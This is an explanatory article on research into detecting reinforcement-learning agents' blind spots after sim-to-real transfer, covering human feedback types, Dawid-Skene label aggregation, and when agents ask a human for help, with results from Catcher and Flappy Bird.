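# Ramya Ramakrishnan, Ece Kamar and colleagues on detecting blind spots for safe sim-to-real transfer

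## What is a blind spot, and why can the agent not find it alone?

Engineers often train robots and self-driving cars in a simulator, a program that imitates the world where the machine will work. Practice there is cheap and a crash hurts nobody, but no simulator contains everything. Suppose a driving simulator has cars and trucks but no ambulances. On a real road, the trained car mistakes an ambulance for a big white car and keeps driving when it should pull over. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, use this example to introduce what they call a blind spot. They propose using human feedback to learn where such errors are likely, so that the machine can ask for help there.

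Ramya Ramakrishnan was a graduate student at MIT during this work, and Julie Shah led the Interactive Robotics Group there. Ece Kamar, Debadeepta Dey and Eric Horvitz were at Microsoft Research. The same five people had already published the core of the method in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018). The 2020 article uses the same method and both test games, and its main result tables are identical, so it does not independently replicate the earlier results. It adds tests with imperfect demonstrators and imperfectly trained agents, and two ways of improving the training data.

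### The formal problem

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and training searches for one that collects as much reward as possible over time. The value of an action, or Q-value, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and chooses well afterwards.

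Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in a simulator and then running it in the real world, and it often works. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) credit it with four-legged robots that cross rough terrain and racing drones that beat human champions. They also point out that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies, and then fail in the real world.

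Ramakrishnan and colleagues model the simulator as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. In the simulator, the agent perceives the whole state. The target environment, where the agent has to work afterwards, contains distinctions that the agent cannot perceive, so they model it as a partially observable Markov decision process. This has the same actions, its own transitions and rewards, and an observation function that maps each real state *s* to an agent observation *o*. The possible observations are the simulator's states. Two real states that differ only in a feature the agent cannot perceive, such as flashing lights, give the same *o*.

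An oracle, meant to be a human, sees the real state. The oracle has an acceptability function *A(s, a)*, which returns 0 if action *a* is acceptable in state *s* and 1 if it is not (so 1 is the bad value). It also has a policy of its own, optimal in the target environment, with which it can demonstrate the task. It gives only a limited number of labels, the budget. From these labels and the policy π learned in simulation, the agent must estimate for every observation the probability that it is a blind spot. The definition is:

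*o* is a blind spot if there is a real state *s* that gives the observation *o* and for which *A(s, π(o))* = 1.

One bad state is enough to make an observation a blind spot, however rare that state is. If "big white car ahead" stands for a thousand delivery vans and one ambulance, and the policy is to drive on, the ambulance alone makes that observation a blind spot. A single "unacceptable" verdict on the agent's own action therefore proves that an observation is a blind spot, but a thousand "acceptable" verdicts don't prove it safe, because the next vehicle may be an ambulance. Because of this asymmetry, the labels need statistical treatment before a model can learn from them.

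By definition, a blind spot also depends on the agent's policy. A car that cannot distinguish a red van from a blue one has no blind spot there, because the same action suits both. A car that pulled over for every large white vehicle would make no mistake with ambulances, but it would make one with vans if the oracle finds needless stopping unacceptable.

### Why the usual safeguards miss it

More practice in the simulator cannot help. The policy has one action for each observation, so it must treat the ambulance and the van alike, and the simulator never penalizes it for doing so.

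A better simulator is a more serious proposal, but it would not remove this blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues discuss photorealistic driving simulators such as AirSim and CARLA, and domain randomization, which trains the agent on many variants of a task so that it copes better with a world that differs from all of them. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a simulator need not match reality exactly, because a policy that is robust to the differences can transfer anyway. But a robust policy needs one rule that works well across the differences, and no such rule exists here, because the car should stop for the ambulance and drive on for the van. Even a simulator full of ambulances would not help a car that cannot tell them from vans. An engineer who knew which feature was missing could add it, but some gap usually remains even after extensive engineering.

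Memory might partly solve the problem. Aljalbout and colleagues define a policy over beliefs, which the agent updates from everything it has perceived and done. A car that remembered how the traffic ahead had just behaved could perhaps guess that an ambulance was nearby. But the policies in the blind spot papers use only the current observation, and even with memory, an agent that had never encountered an ambulance in training would not have learned what the traffic's behavior meant.

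Some methods let an agent measure its own uncertainty. Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite a robot that slows down where it is unsure of its predictions and speeds up where it is confident. This is sensible when unfamiliar things look unfamiliar, but to the agent, the ambulance looks like the thousands of big white cars it has already seen, so it is highly confident where it is wrong.

Novelty detection, which flags inputs that differ from the training data, has the same difficulty, because it relies on a feature that distinguishes the new input. Evidence from image classifiers suggests that this is hard to fix. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A standard measure of distance in the network's internal features separated the dogs from the familiar images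 with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing. The training task did not require features that tell a dog from a cat, so the network had not learned them. Performance improved slowly with model size, and on a hard benchmark the largest model still had more than 5% error due to features that did not distinguish new images from old. Estimates of a model's uncertainty about its parameters became less useful as the training data grew, which is a problem for an agent whose main advantage is unlimited practice. The car's case is worse because the agent's input does not contain the difference at all, whereas the images in these tests did show how a dog differs from a cat.

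Novelty detection can also raise false alarms. Between their two papers on the core method, the group worked with Besmira Nushi, also of Microsoft Research, on a variant in which the agent can perceive the relevant features but has learned to ignore them. The human has blind spots too in this variant. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) built a driving game with green trees in the simulator and red trees outside it. When they left out the step that discards irrelevant features, their system treated the red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control.

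Much research uses human feedback to correct the policy, but a corrected policy still has only one action for situations the agent cannot tell apart. Suppose that one big white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance. Retraining for reward would teach the car to keep driving, unless the penalty for failing to yield is more than 999 times the penalty for a needless stop, in which case the car would learn to stop for every van. Both policies are wrong for some vehicles. A map of likely errors leaves the policy unchanged and gives the car a third option, asking someone who can see the difference. In their 2019 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues give a further reason to map errors, which is that learning the correct policy can take much more data than learning where the current one fails.

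The map lacks the same information as the policy, so it cannot distinguish the ambulance from the van either, and the car will also ask about vans. The car will ask less often if the dangerous states fall into a narrow class of observations.

### The assumption underneath

The oracle will label only a small part of what the agent may encounter, so the agent has to generalize to unlabeled observations. To make this possible, Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots tend to occur together with something the agent does perceive, rather than at random. The car has no feature for "emergency vehicle", but it perceives size and color, which tend to be similar across ambulances.

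Kamar and Horvitz relied on the same assumption in earlier work on classifiers. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) searched for errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. For example, a model trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats may confidently label a white dog a cat. They grouped similar inputs and used a limited number of questions to an oracle, mostly on the groups where they found errors. Their procedure does not directly apply to agents, because an agent's states come in sequences that depend on who is acting, several actions may be acceptable where a classifier has one right label, and a single rare mistake can be catastrophic.

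Lakkaraju and colleagues say that if the assumption fails, no learning algorithm would do better than blind search. An agent would still know the blind spots that the oracle had pointed out, but it could learn nothing from them about other places and would have to guess. In practice the assumption will usually hold to some degree. In their 2019 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues imagine a noisy feature that picks out 30% of ambulances. Their model could then learn to hand over control in those cases, but the other 70% would remain a danger. Ambulances are a fairly easy example, since people paint them to stand out. Black ice would be harder, because a car without a thermometer might perceive nothing that correlates with it.

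### Two games and a simulated oracle

In the experiments, the "real world" is a modified version of the game in which the agent trained, and the "human" is a program. MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) acknowledges this in its account of the research, *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, and names work with real vehicles and robots as the next step.

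In the first game, Catcher, fruit falls straight down from a random point at the top of the screen, and the agent moves a paddle left or right along the bottom or keeps it still. The agent perceives three numbers: the paddle's horizontal position *x*<sub>p</sub> and the fruit's position (*x*<sub>f</sub>, *y*<sub>f</sub>). In training, the reward is *W* − |*x*<sub>p</sub> − *x*<sub>f</sub>|, where *W* is the width of the screen, so the agent does best directly under the fruit. In the target environment, the left half of the screen works the same way. In the right half, the fruit is ordinary with probability *p* and otherwise "bad". The reward for a bad fruit is |*x*<sub>p</sub> − *x*<sub>f</sub>|, which grows with distance, with an additional −100 if the paddle is directly beneath it. The agent cannot perceive which kind of fruit is falling, so its policy moves the paddle under bad fruit too,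 where the reward is lowest.

The second game is a version of Flappy Bird, in which the agent flies a bird through gaps between pipes by either moving it up or letting it fall. The agent perceives the heights of the top pipe, the bottom pipe and the bird, the bird's velocity, and the distance to the pipes. It gets +10 for passing a pipe, −10 for crashing and +0.1 whenever it flies above a certain height, so it learns to fly high and swoop down into the gap. In the target environment, some pipes are steel and some are copper, but the agent cannot perceive the difference. Steel pipes change nothing, but copper pipes close to the ground can cause heavy wind. At copper pipes, the agent gets +0.1 for flying low and −100 for flying high.

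Both games have the crucial correlation built in. Bad fruit falls only on the right, and the agent knows where the fruit is. Wind occurs when the pipes are near the ground, and the agent knows how high the pipes are. Tests on these games can show whether the method makes good use of such a correlation, but not how often one occurs in the real world.

The oracle judges actions by their values. Ramakrishnan and colleagues first trained an agent in the target environment with every feature visible to get the optimal value *Q(s, a)* of each action in each state. For every action they then computed the gap *Q(s, a\*)* − *Q(s, a)*, which measures how much worse the action is than *a\**, the best action in that state. The lenient oracle accepts an action if its gap is below a chosen percentile of all the gaps. They chose the 95th percentile in Catcher, which makes roughly the worst 5% of possible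 mistakes unacceptable, and the 70th in Flappy Bird. The strict oracle accepts only the optimal action.

The choice of oracle changes which observations count as blind spots. Under the strict oracle, an observation is a blind spot if the agent's action is even slightly worse than the best one in some state that produces it, and many such mistakes are harmless. The lenient oracle comes closer to capturing the serious errors that motivate the research, but it leaves fewer blind spots to learn from, and the agent may more often differ from the oracle without being wrong.

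## How does noisy feedback become a map of blind spots?

The oracle judges the agent's action in one real state at a time, but the agent has to decide whether an observation, which can correspond to many real states, is a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore treat each judgment as a noisy label for the observation. They combine the labels for each observation the agent has visited, then train a classifier to predict which unvisited observations are blind spots.

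### Two kinds of noise

Suppose the car passes ten big white vehicles, and the human beside it objects once, because one of them was an ambulance. Every verdict is correct, but the car can't tell the vehicles apart, so it records nine "acceptable" labels and one "unacceptable" label for what it perceives as the same thing. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state representation noise. It makes only the acceptable labels unreliable, since a single objection proves a blind spot.

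Action mismatch noise arises when the agent watches a human drive and nobody judges what the agent would have done. The agent can only compare the human's action with its own choice and label a mismatch "unacceptable", so these "unacceptable" labels may be false. For example, if the human overtakes a slow van and the agent would have stayed behind it, the agent records an "unacceptable" label even though both actions were fine.

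The two kinds of noise cause opposite errors when the agent ignores them. If it ignores state representation noise, it treats a run of acceptable labels as proof of safety and takes too many risks, while ignoring mismatch noise makes it treat every difference in driving style as a danger and ask for help far too often.

### Who acts and who judges

In corrections, the agent acts while the oracle watches. When the agent is about to do something unacceptable, the oracle stops it, specifies another action and lets it continue. If the oracle does nothing, the agent records "acceptable", so every step yields a label. Corrections have no mismatch noise because the oracle judges the agent's own action. However, the oracle has to watch the whole time.

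In demonstrations, the oracle performs the task and the agent compares its own action with the oracle's at each step. A match counts as "acceptable" and a mismatch as "unacceptable", so these labels have both kinds of noise. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect demonstrations to be easier to get than corrections, since the oracle only has to do the task.

Reviewed demonstrations start the same way, but afterwards the agent asks the oracle whether its own action would have been acceptable at each mismatch. The answers remove the mismatch noise. Reviewed demonstrations then differ from corrections only in who was acting and, as a result, which situations came up.

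That difference matters because whoever acts determines which states get labels. Demonstrations cover the states a competent player reaches, and corrections cover those the agent reaches under supervision. To measure the effect of this sampling bias, Ramakrishnan and colleagues added two conditions in which a program draws states at random from the target environment. In one, the oracle judges the agent's action in each state, which leaves only state representation noise. In the other, the agent records whether its action matches the oracle's, which introduces both kinds of noise. The group concedes in its 2018 paper that neither condition is realistic, because people don't give feedback on randomly chosen states. With a real car, somebody would have to stage arbitrary traffic situations, including some just before a crash.

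### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The group combines the labels with a statistical method from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) presented it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* as a way to estimate how often each observer errs when nobody knows a patient's true condition. In their data, reanalyzed in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023), anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. In the blind spot work, observations take the place of patients, and the two true classes are "safe" and "blind spot".

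Suppose observation *i* has *n*<sub>i</sub> labels, of which *u*<sub>i</sub> are "unacceptable". Let *b*<sub>i</sub> be the estimated probability that it is a blind spot. For two classes, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start from the label averages: *b*<sub>i</sub> = *u*<sub>i</sub> / *n*<sub>i</sub>. An observation with one unacceptable label in ten starts at 0.1.
2. Estimate the prior of blind spots, α, as the average of *b*<sub>i</sub> over all *N* visited observations: α = Σ *b*<sub>i</sub> / *N*.
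3. Estimate the table of error rates. The rate of unacceptable labels among blind spots is *r*<sub>B</sub> = Σ *b*<sub>i</sub>*u*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *b*<sub>i</sub>*n*<sub>i</sub>, and among safe observations it is *r*<sub>S</sub> = Σ (1 − *b*<sub>i</sub>)*u*<sub>i</sub> / Σ (1 − *b*<sub>i</sub>)*n*<sub>i</sub>. An observation with *b*<sub>i</sub> = 0.1 thus counts 10% toward the first rate and 90% toward the second.
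4. Re-estimate each *b*<sub>i</sub> with Bayes' rule. Compute *B* = α · *r*<sub>B</sub><sup>u</sup> · (1 − *r*<sub>B</sub>)<sup>n−u</sup> and *S* = (1 − α) · *r*<sub>S</sub><sup>u</sup> · (1 − *r*<sub>S</sub>)<sup>n−u</sup>, where *u* and *n* are the counts for that observation. The new value is *b*<sub>i</sub> = *B* / (*B* + *S*).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The algorithm can work without any true labels because each observation receives several labels. If most observations have a mismatch about 10% of the time and a smaller group has one about 40% of the time, two rates fit the counts better than one, and the algorithm settles near those two rates. With only one label per observation, it could not find this pattern. The formulas are symmetrical between the two classes, so only the starting averages determine which group ends up as the blind spots, because observations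 with more unacceptable labels start with a higher *b*<sub>i</sub>.

The agent's action in a safe observation is acceptable in every state that maps to that observation, so without mismatch noise, a safe observation can never receive an unacceptable label. In that case, Ramakrishnan and colleagues fix *r*<sub>S</sub> at 0, and the algorithm estimates only α and *r*<sub>B</sub>. With mismatches, safe observations can receive either label, so the algorithm must also estimate *r*<sub>S</sub>.

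As an example with invented numbers, suppose the prior probability of a blind spot is 0.2 and blind spots draw an unacceptable label 10% of the time. An observation has received ten acceptable labels. A safe observation always produces this result, and a blind spot produces it with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. The probability of a blind spot is therefore 0.2 × 0.35 / (0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 1), or about 8%, down from 20%. If one of the ten labels is unacceptable, *S* becomes 0 and the observation is certainly a blind spot, although it would be classified as safe by a majority vote of nine to one. An MIT News article on the research uses the same ratio to explain why a simple tally is not enough.

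With mismatch noise, if the prior is still 0.2 and unacceptable labels appear 10% of the time in safe observations and 40% of the time in blind spots, then three unacceptable labels out of ten give a blind-spot probability of about 48%, and four give about 85%. At these rates, changing one label from acceptable to unacceptable multiplies the odds of a blind spot by six, so a single label can change how an observation is classified. A majority vote would call the observation safe in both cases.

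### What the algorithm assumes

Dawid and Skene estimated a separate error table for each observer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use one table for all labels, as if they all came from a single rater. Pullin and colleagues call this variant the homogeneous model. It is reasonable for one simulated oracle but would be less reasonable for a group of people, because some grab the wheel sooner than others.

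More worryingly, the single table gives all blind spots the same rate *r*<sub>B</sub>, although the rate depends on how common the dangerous state is. Suppose again that the prior is 0.2 and that one big white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance. A hundred acceptable labels should then lower the probability of a blind spot only to about 18%, because a hundred such vehicles will usually include no ambulance. With a shared rate of 10%, the formula gives less than one in 100,000. The algorithm is therefore most overconfident about the rarest dangers. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, criticize the Dawid-Skene model on similar grounds. It adjusts for the accuracy of the raters but does not capture how the ratings are distributed, so they add parameters for differences between the items, such as how hard each one is to rate. The game Catcher hardly tests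 this weakness, because a bad fruit is equally likely everywhere on the right half of the screen.

The algorithm also assumes that the labels for an observation are independent once its true class is fixed. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that when this assumption fails, methods such as Dawid-Skene can count the same evidence more than once and become confidently wrong. Labels from a drive are rarely independent. A car that follows one van for ten seconds may collect ten acceptable labels from a single encounter. In the first example above, ten independent labels lowered the probability to 8%, while a single label would lower it only to 18%.

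Such dependence can greatly reduce the information in a set of labels. In a different setting, where AI models judge the answers of other models, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of ρ = 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which they report in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. By the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that labels from trajectories are not independent, but their version of Dawid-Skene does not correct for this.

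### From visited observations to the whole map

After aggregation, each visited observation has an estimated label and a confidence in that label. The group uses these to train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. Labels with higher confidence get more weight in training. The forest's input is what the agent perceives, and its output is the probability that an observation is a blind spot, including for observations that nobody has labeled. MIT News compares the result to a heat map.

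Blind spots are usually rare, which makes training difficult. If they make up 2% of the observations, a model that labels every observation safe is right 98% of the time but finds no blind spots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore oversample, repeating the blind spot examples until both classes are equally large. They try random settings for the forest and keep those with the best average F1-score in three-fold cross-validation, which trains on two thirds of the data and tests on the remaining third, repeating until each third has been tested once.

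After oversampling, the forest trains on as many blind spots as safe observations, so it overestimates how common blind spots are. To compensate, the group keeps 30% of the data out of the final training and uses it to set the threshold above which an observation counts as a blind spot. They choose the threshold so that the predicted share of blind spots in the held-out data equals the prior that Dawid-Skene estimated. If the prior is 0.2 and there are 300 held-out observations, about 60 of them should lie above the threshold. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this calibration, but it changes only the cutoff, not the inflated probabilities.

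An error in the prior therefore carries over into the map. If Dawid-Skene estimates that 5% of observations are blind spots when the true share is 20%, the model will flag about 5% of the held-out observations, however well the forest ranks them.

### Does the aggregation help?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared Dawid-Skene with two simpler methods. Majority vote gives each observation its most frequent label, and the other skips aggregation and passes every label to the classifier. They ran the experiment 25 times in Catcher, using only the kinds of feedback with mismatch noise, where they expected Dawid-Skene to help most. The comparison therefore does not show how much Dawid-Skene adds for corrections, where a simple rule already identifies every observation with an unacceptable label. They measured the F1-score on observations that had received labels, weighted by how often the trained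 agent visits them.

With randomly drawn states, Dawid-Skene did much better than majority vote or no aggregation, whether the oracle was strict or lenient. Majority vote labeled most observations safe because acceptable labels were much more common. Without aggregation, the estimate of the prior was poor. With demonstrations, all the scores fell. Dawid-Skene kept its lead under the strict oracle but only equaled majority vote under the lenient one, though both were much better than no aggregation. This is disappointing because demonstrations are the easiest realistic feedback to collect, and the lenient oracle is the one that singles out serious errors.

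A later analysis in the same article explains what goes wrong. In demonstrations by an optimal player, the safe observations in Catcher fall into two groups. On the left half of the screen, the game is the same as in training, so the agent and the oracle always agree. On the right half, the agent's action often differs from the oracle's even in some safe observations. Dawid-Skene divides observations into two groups by their label proportions. Here it separated the observations without any mismatch from all the rest, which grouped many safe observations with the blind spots. Even with 50,000 labels, it classified only 48% of the observations correctly. More data of the same kind cannot fix this, because the division reflects a real pattern in the labels that does not correspond to danger.

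### Why random sampling wins

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted blind spots that are real) and recall (the share of real blind spots that the model finds). A model that finds half of the blind spots and is right in half of its warnings scores 0.5. The table gives the scores in Catcher with Dawid-Skene for observations that had received labels ("seen") and for new ones ("unseen").

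| Feedback | Strict oracle, seen | Strict oracle, unseen | Lenient oracle, seen | Lenient oracle, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, oracle judges the action | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, matches and mismatches | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |

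With random states, mismatch noise did no visible harm. Under the lenient oracle, the noisier labels scored higher on unseen observations (0.833 against 0.700), though the table gives no margins of error and part of that gap may be chance. How the states were sampled mattered much more. Under the strict oracle, corrections and random states with verdicts have the same kind of label and noise, yet the score on unseen observations falls from 0.994 to 0.461.

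The reason is that a good player avoids danger. In Catcher, the oracle moves toward good fruit and away from bad fruit, so demonstrations never show the paddle close to a bad fruit. The agent treats all fruit as good, so it does move close to bad fruit. This is worse than missing data because the agent cannot tell the fruits apart. Demonstrations include the observation "paddle close to the fruit" only when the fruit is good, so it is repeatedly labeled acceptable even though it is a blind spot. Similarly, a careful driver pulls over as soon as an ambulance appears, so a car learning from that driver would encounter "big white vehicle right behind me at full speed" only with vans. These misleading labels help explain why the scores are low even for observations that had received labels.

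With corrections, the agent itself is acting, so it gets closer to danger than in demonstrations, but how close depends on the oracle. A strict oracle intervenes at every departure from the best action. This keeps the agent on nearly the same path as a demonstration, so corrections and demonstrations score almost the same. A lenient oracle intervenes only when an action is very bad. The agent gets further toward the bad fruit, and corrections score 0.520 on unseen observations, about twice the score for demonstrations. The oracle still steers the agent away before it reaches the worst places, so those never receive labels. A more patient supervisor would produce a better map, but would also have to let the car get closer to an accident.

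Reviewed demonstrations did worst, although their labels are more accurate than those of ordinary demonstrations. Under the lenient oracle, the review changed most mismatches to acceptable labels, and few unacceptable labels remained because the demonstrations had avoided the real dangers. This made the estimated prior less accurate and left the classifier with little to learn from. Ordinary demonstrations still included false alarms, some of which fell on real blind spots.

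## When does the agent ask for help, and how much does asking achieve?

Once the agent has a blind spot model, it returns to the target environment and uses the model to decide when to ask. At each step, it:

1. computes the probability that its current observation *o* is a blind spot;
2. takes its usual action π(*o*) if that probability is below the threshold;
3. otherwise asks the oracle for the best action in the real state, and takes it;
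4. goes back to its own policy for the next step.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this oracle-in-the-loop execution. Each answer covers only one step. A car that asks about a big white vehicle and is told to pull over has to ask again a moment later, because it still can't tell the ambulance from a van. MIT CSAIL quotes Ramakrishnan as saying the system can "query a human for the acceptable action", but the simulated oracle goes slightly further and always gives the optimal one.

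### What the threshold leaves out

The threshold depends only on the estimated share of blind spots, not on how much damage an error does or how much trouble a question causes, so a car and a robot vacuum cleaner with the same labels would get the same threshold. The F1-score used to tune the model doesn't reflect these differences either, because it gives precision and recall equal weight. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that one could choose another threshold where errors do more harm than questions, but they leave a proper way of weighing the two to future work.

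A simple version of such a rule follows from a principle that Elkan (2001) states for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: choose the option with the lowest expected cost. For example, let *p* be the probability that the agent's next action is an error, *E* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a question. Acting alone has an expected cost of *pE*. Asking costs *c*, provided the answer always prevents the error. The agent should therefore ask when *p* > *c*/*E*. If an error is as bad as a hundred questions, it should ask whenever the risk of an error is above 1%.

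If answers prevented only half of the errors, asking would be worth half as much and the threshold would double to 2%. In the 2019 variant by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, where the human has blind spots too, the system gives control to the agent or the human, whichever seems safer.

The blind spot model estimates whether an observation is dangerous in at least one real state, whereas *p* in the rule is the chance that the action is wrong this time. If one big white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, "big white car ahead" is certainly a blind spot, but the risk at each encounter is only 0.1%. If an error is a hundred times as bad as a question, the car should drive on without asking. It should ask only if failing to yield is worse than a thousand questions, which it may well be. To apply the rule, the agent would need to estimate how often the dangerous state occurs and correct for oversampling,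 which inflates the model's probabilities.

Two of the five researchers worked out a fuller version for classification in the same year. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) describes programs that decide, for each image, whether to consult a person who may be wrong. One kind of program learns from past answers how people tend to respond. It estimates how good its decision would be after hearing an answer, averaged over the possible answers, and consults the person if the improvement over deciding alone exceeds a penalty for asking. The researchers tested the programs on galaxy images labeled by volunteers and tissue slides that pathologists had examined for the spread of breast cancer. Training a program to predict and to choose when to ask at the same time usually worked better than training the predictor first and adding the questions later. On the slides,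 the advantage grew when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm. This suggests that how serious each kind of error is should influence how a blind spot model learns, and not just where its threshold lies.

Classifying images is easier than driving in one respect, because a wrong label on one galaxy does not change which galaxy comes next. Asking for help can also improve later decisions. In the setting of *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025), the agent either asks an expert and takes a fixed loss, or guesses and risks a larger one. It keeps the expert's answers as data for later decisions, but learns nothing from a guess. Under the rule of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, an answer gives the agent an action but does not update the model.

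### Results in Flappy Bird and Catcher

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare their agent with one that never asks and one that asks at every step. These are the results in Flappy Bird, where flying high at a copper pipe costs 100 points:

| Agent | Lenient oracle: reward | Lenient oracle: steps with a question | Strict oracle: reward | Strict oracle: steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.66 | 100% | 12.69 | 100% |
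| Never asks | −316.17 | 0% | −318.77 | 0% |
| Corrections | −125.44 | 14% | −147.21 | 21% |
| Demonstrations | −186.46 | 23% | −197.84 | 20% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −373.46 | 5% | −151.15 | 25% |

With a lenient oracle, the agent trained on corrections closes about 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, and it asks at 14% of its steps. The agent trained on demonstrations closes about 39% and asks more questions. The agent trained on reviewed demonstrations does worse than if it had never asked. With a strict oracle, training on corrections closes about 52% of the gap, reviewed demonstrations 51% and demonstrations 36%.

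In the corrections condition, the agent clearly asks for help at useful times. If the benefit grew in proportion to the number of questions, asking at random 14% of the time would close only 14% of the gap. Testing an agent that asked at random would have given a better comparison than this guess, because a few lucky answers might keep the bird low for a while.

The remaining errors are still serious, since the best of the three agents scores 138 points less than an agent that always asks, a gap larger than one 100-point penalty. Asking on 14% of decisions would also be burdensome outside a game. A car that made one decision per second would ask about eight times a minute, though the questions would probably come in clusters.

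These rewards include no penalty for asking, so an agent that always asks an optimal oracle is bound to do best. For a rough calculation of how a penalty would change the ranking, suppose that all runs are equally long and that asking at every step of a run incurs a penalty of *K* points. With the lenient oracle, the agent trained on corrections then scores −125.44 − 0.14*K*, against 12.66 − *K* for always asking and −316.17 for never asking. It beats both if *K* is between about 161 and 1,362. Below that range, always asking is best, and above it, never asking is best. The blind spot model is thus useful for a wide range of penalties, but its threshold doesn't change with the penalty.

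Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that in Catcher, the agent earned more reward than one that never asked, whichever feedback it had learned from. With a lenient oracle, the agent again asked fewer questions when trained on corrections than on demonstrations, but this time it also earned less reward. An agent trained on 50,000 labels from demonstrations scored 44.855, fairly close to the best possible reward, and asked at 28.8% of its steps. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the best kind of feedback depends on the task.

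### Why a poor map can work and a cleaner one can fail

It is surprising that demonstrations succeeded in Catcher, because under the lenient oracle they had produced a much poorer map than corrections did. Even with 50,000 labels, when the agent came close to the best reward, the F1-score on new observations was only 0.258.

This happens because false alarms can protect the agent. When a bad fruit is far away, the oracle moves further from it while the agent would move closer. The agent records a mismatch, and the model learns to classify such observations as blind spots, although one step toward a distant fruit does little harm. When the agent later asks for help in those places, the oracle tells it to move away, so it never gets near the bad fruit, where its map is wrong. Each of these questions counts as a mistake in the F1-score, but the reward depends only on what happens to the paddle,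 and asking changes where the paddle goes.

Reviewing the mismatches removes this protection. The lenient oracle judges the step toward the distant fruit acceptable, so the agent no longer asks for help there. It follows its own policy toward the fruit until it reaches places that the demonstrations never showed with a bad fruit, where it has not learned to ask. The same thing happens in Flappy Bird. At the start of a run, the oracle demonstrates flying low but, in the review, accepts the agent's higher path. The agent asks at only 5% of its steps and ends up flying high at copper pipes.

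The oracle's judgments are correct according to its Q-values, but Q-values assume that the agent chooses well afterwards. One step toward a bad fruit does little harm if the next step leads away, but this agent keeps moving toward the fruit. An oracle that judged each step by where the agent's own policy would lead would reject these steps much earlier. The strict oracle also avoids the problem, since it rejects every step that is worse than the best one. With the strict oracle in Catcher, reviewed and ordinary demonstrations lead the agent to ask for help in the same places.

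This explains why an agent would do no better than one that never asks, but not why it lost a further 57 points in Flappy Bird. Chance may be part of the reason, as the table gives no margins of error. A few answers may also have kept the bird in the air longer, so that it met more copper pipes and collected more penalties.

### Spreading labels to places the agent never reached

The 2020 article improves the training data in two ways. The first concerns corrections, which leave the most dangerous situations without labels. If a run of Catcher begins with the paddle close to a bad fruit, the model has little information about that situation and the agent doesn't ask for help.

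To test this explanation, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent collect labels without correcting it. The oracle still judged each action, but the agent carried on and went right up to the bad fruit. The resulting model earned much more reward in Catcher. Collecting data this way with a real car would be dangerous, so they looked for a safe way to get similar labels.

They solve this by predicting where the agent would have gone. The system uses the corrections data to estimate a transition model, which gives the probability of each next observation after a given observation and action. When the oracle calls an action unacceptable, the system also gives that label to the observations that would probably have followed over the next few steps. For example, if the oracle stops the paddle five positions away from a bad fruit, the observations at four and three positions can also receive an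 "unacceptable" label, although the paddle never went there. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also suggest weakening the label over a longer sequence, or using the simulator's transitions when real data are scarce.

In Catcher, the agent then did about as well as it had with the unsafe data collection. In Flappy Bird, the agent trained on ordinary corrections had asked for help at about 15% of its steps. It had earned far more reward than an agent that never asked, but much less than one that always asked. Spreading the labels brought it closer to the best possible reward.

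Catcher suits this method because the agent can learn how the paddle moves near a bad fruit by watching it move near a good one. The hidden feature changes the reward but not how the fruit falls. Black ice would be harder because it changes how the car moves, so a transition model learned mostly on dry roads would put the labels in the wrong places.

The main risk is that labels spread to safe observations and the model predicts too many blind spots. If the oracle stops a car behind an ambulance, the predicted next few seconds may include stretches of road where driving on would have been fine. The aggregation step for corrections increases this risk because it treats a single "unacceptable" label as proof of a blind spot. If it treats labels on predicted observations the same way, one bad prediction outweighs any number of real "acceptable" labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept a small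 amount of overprediction in exchange for a slightly more cautious agent.

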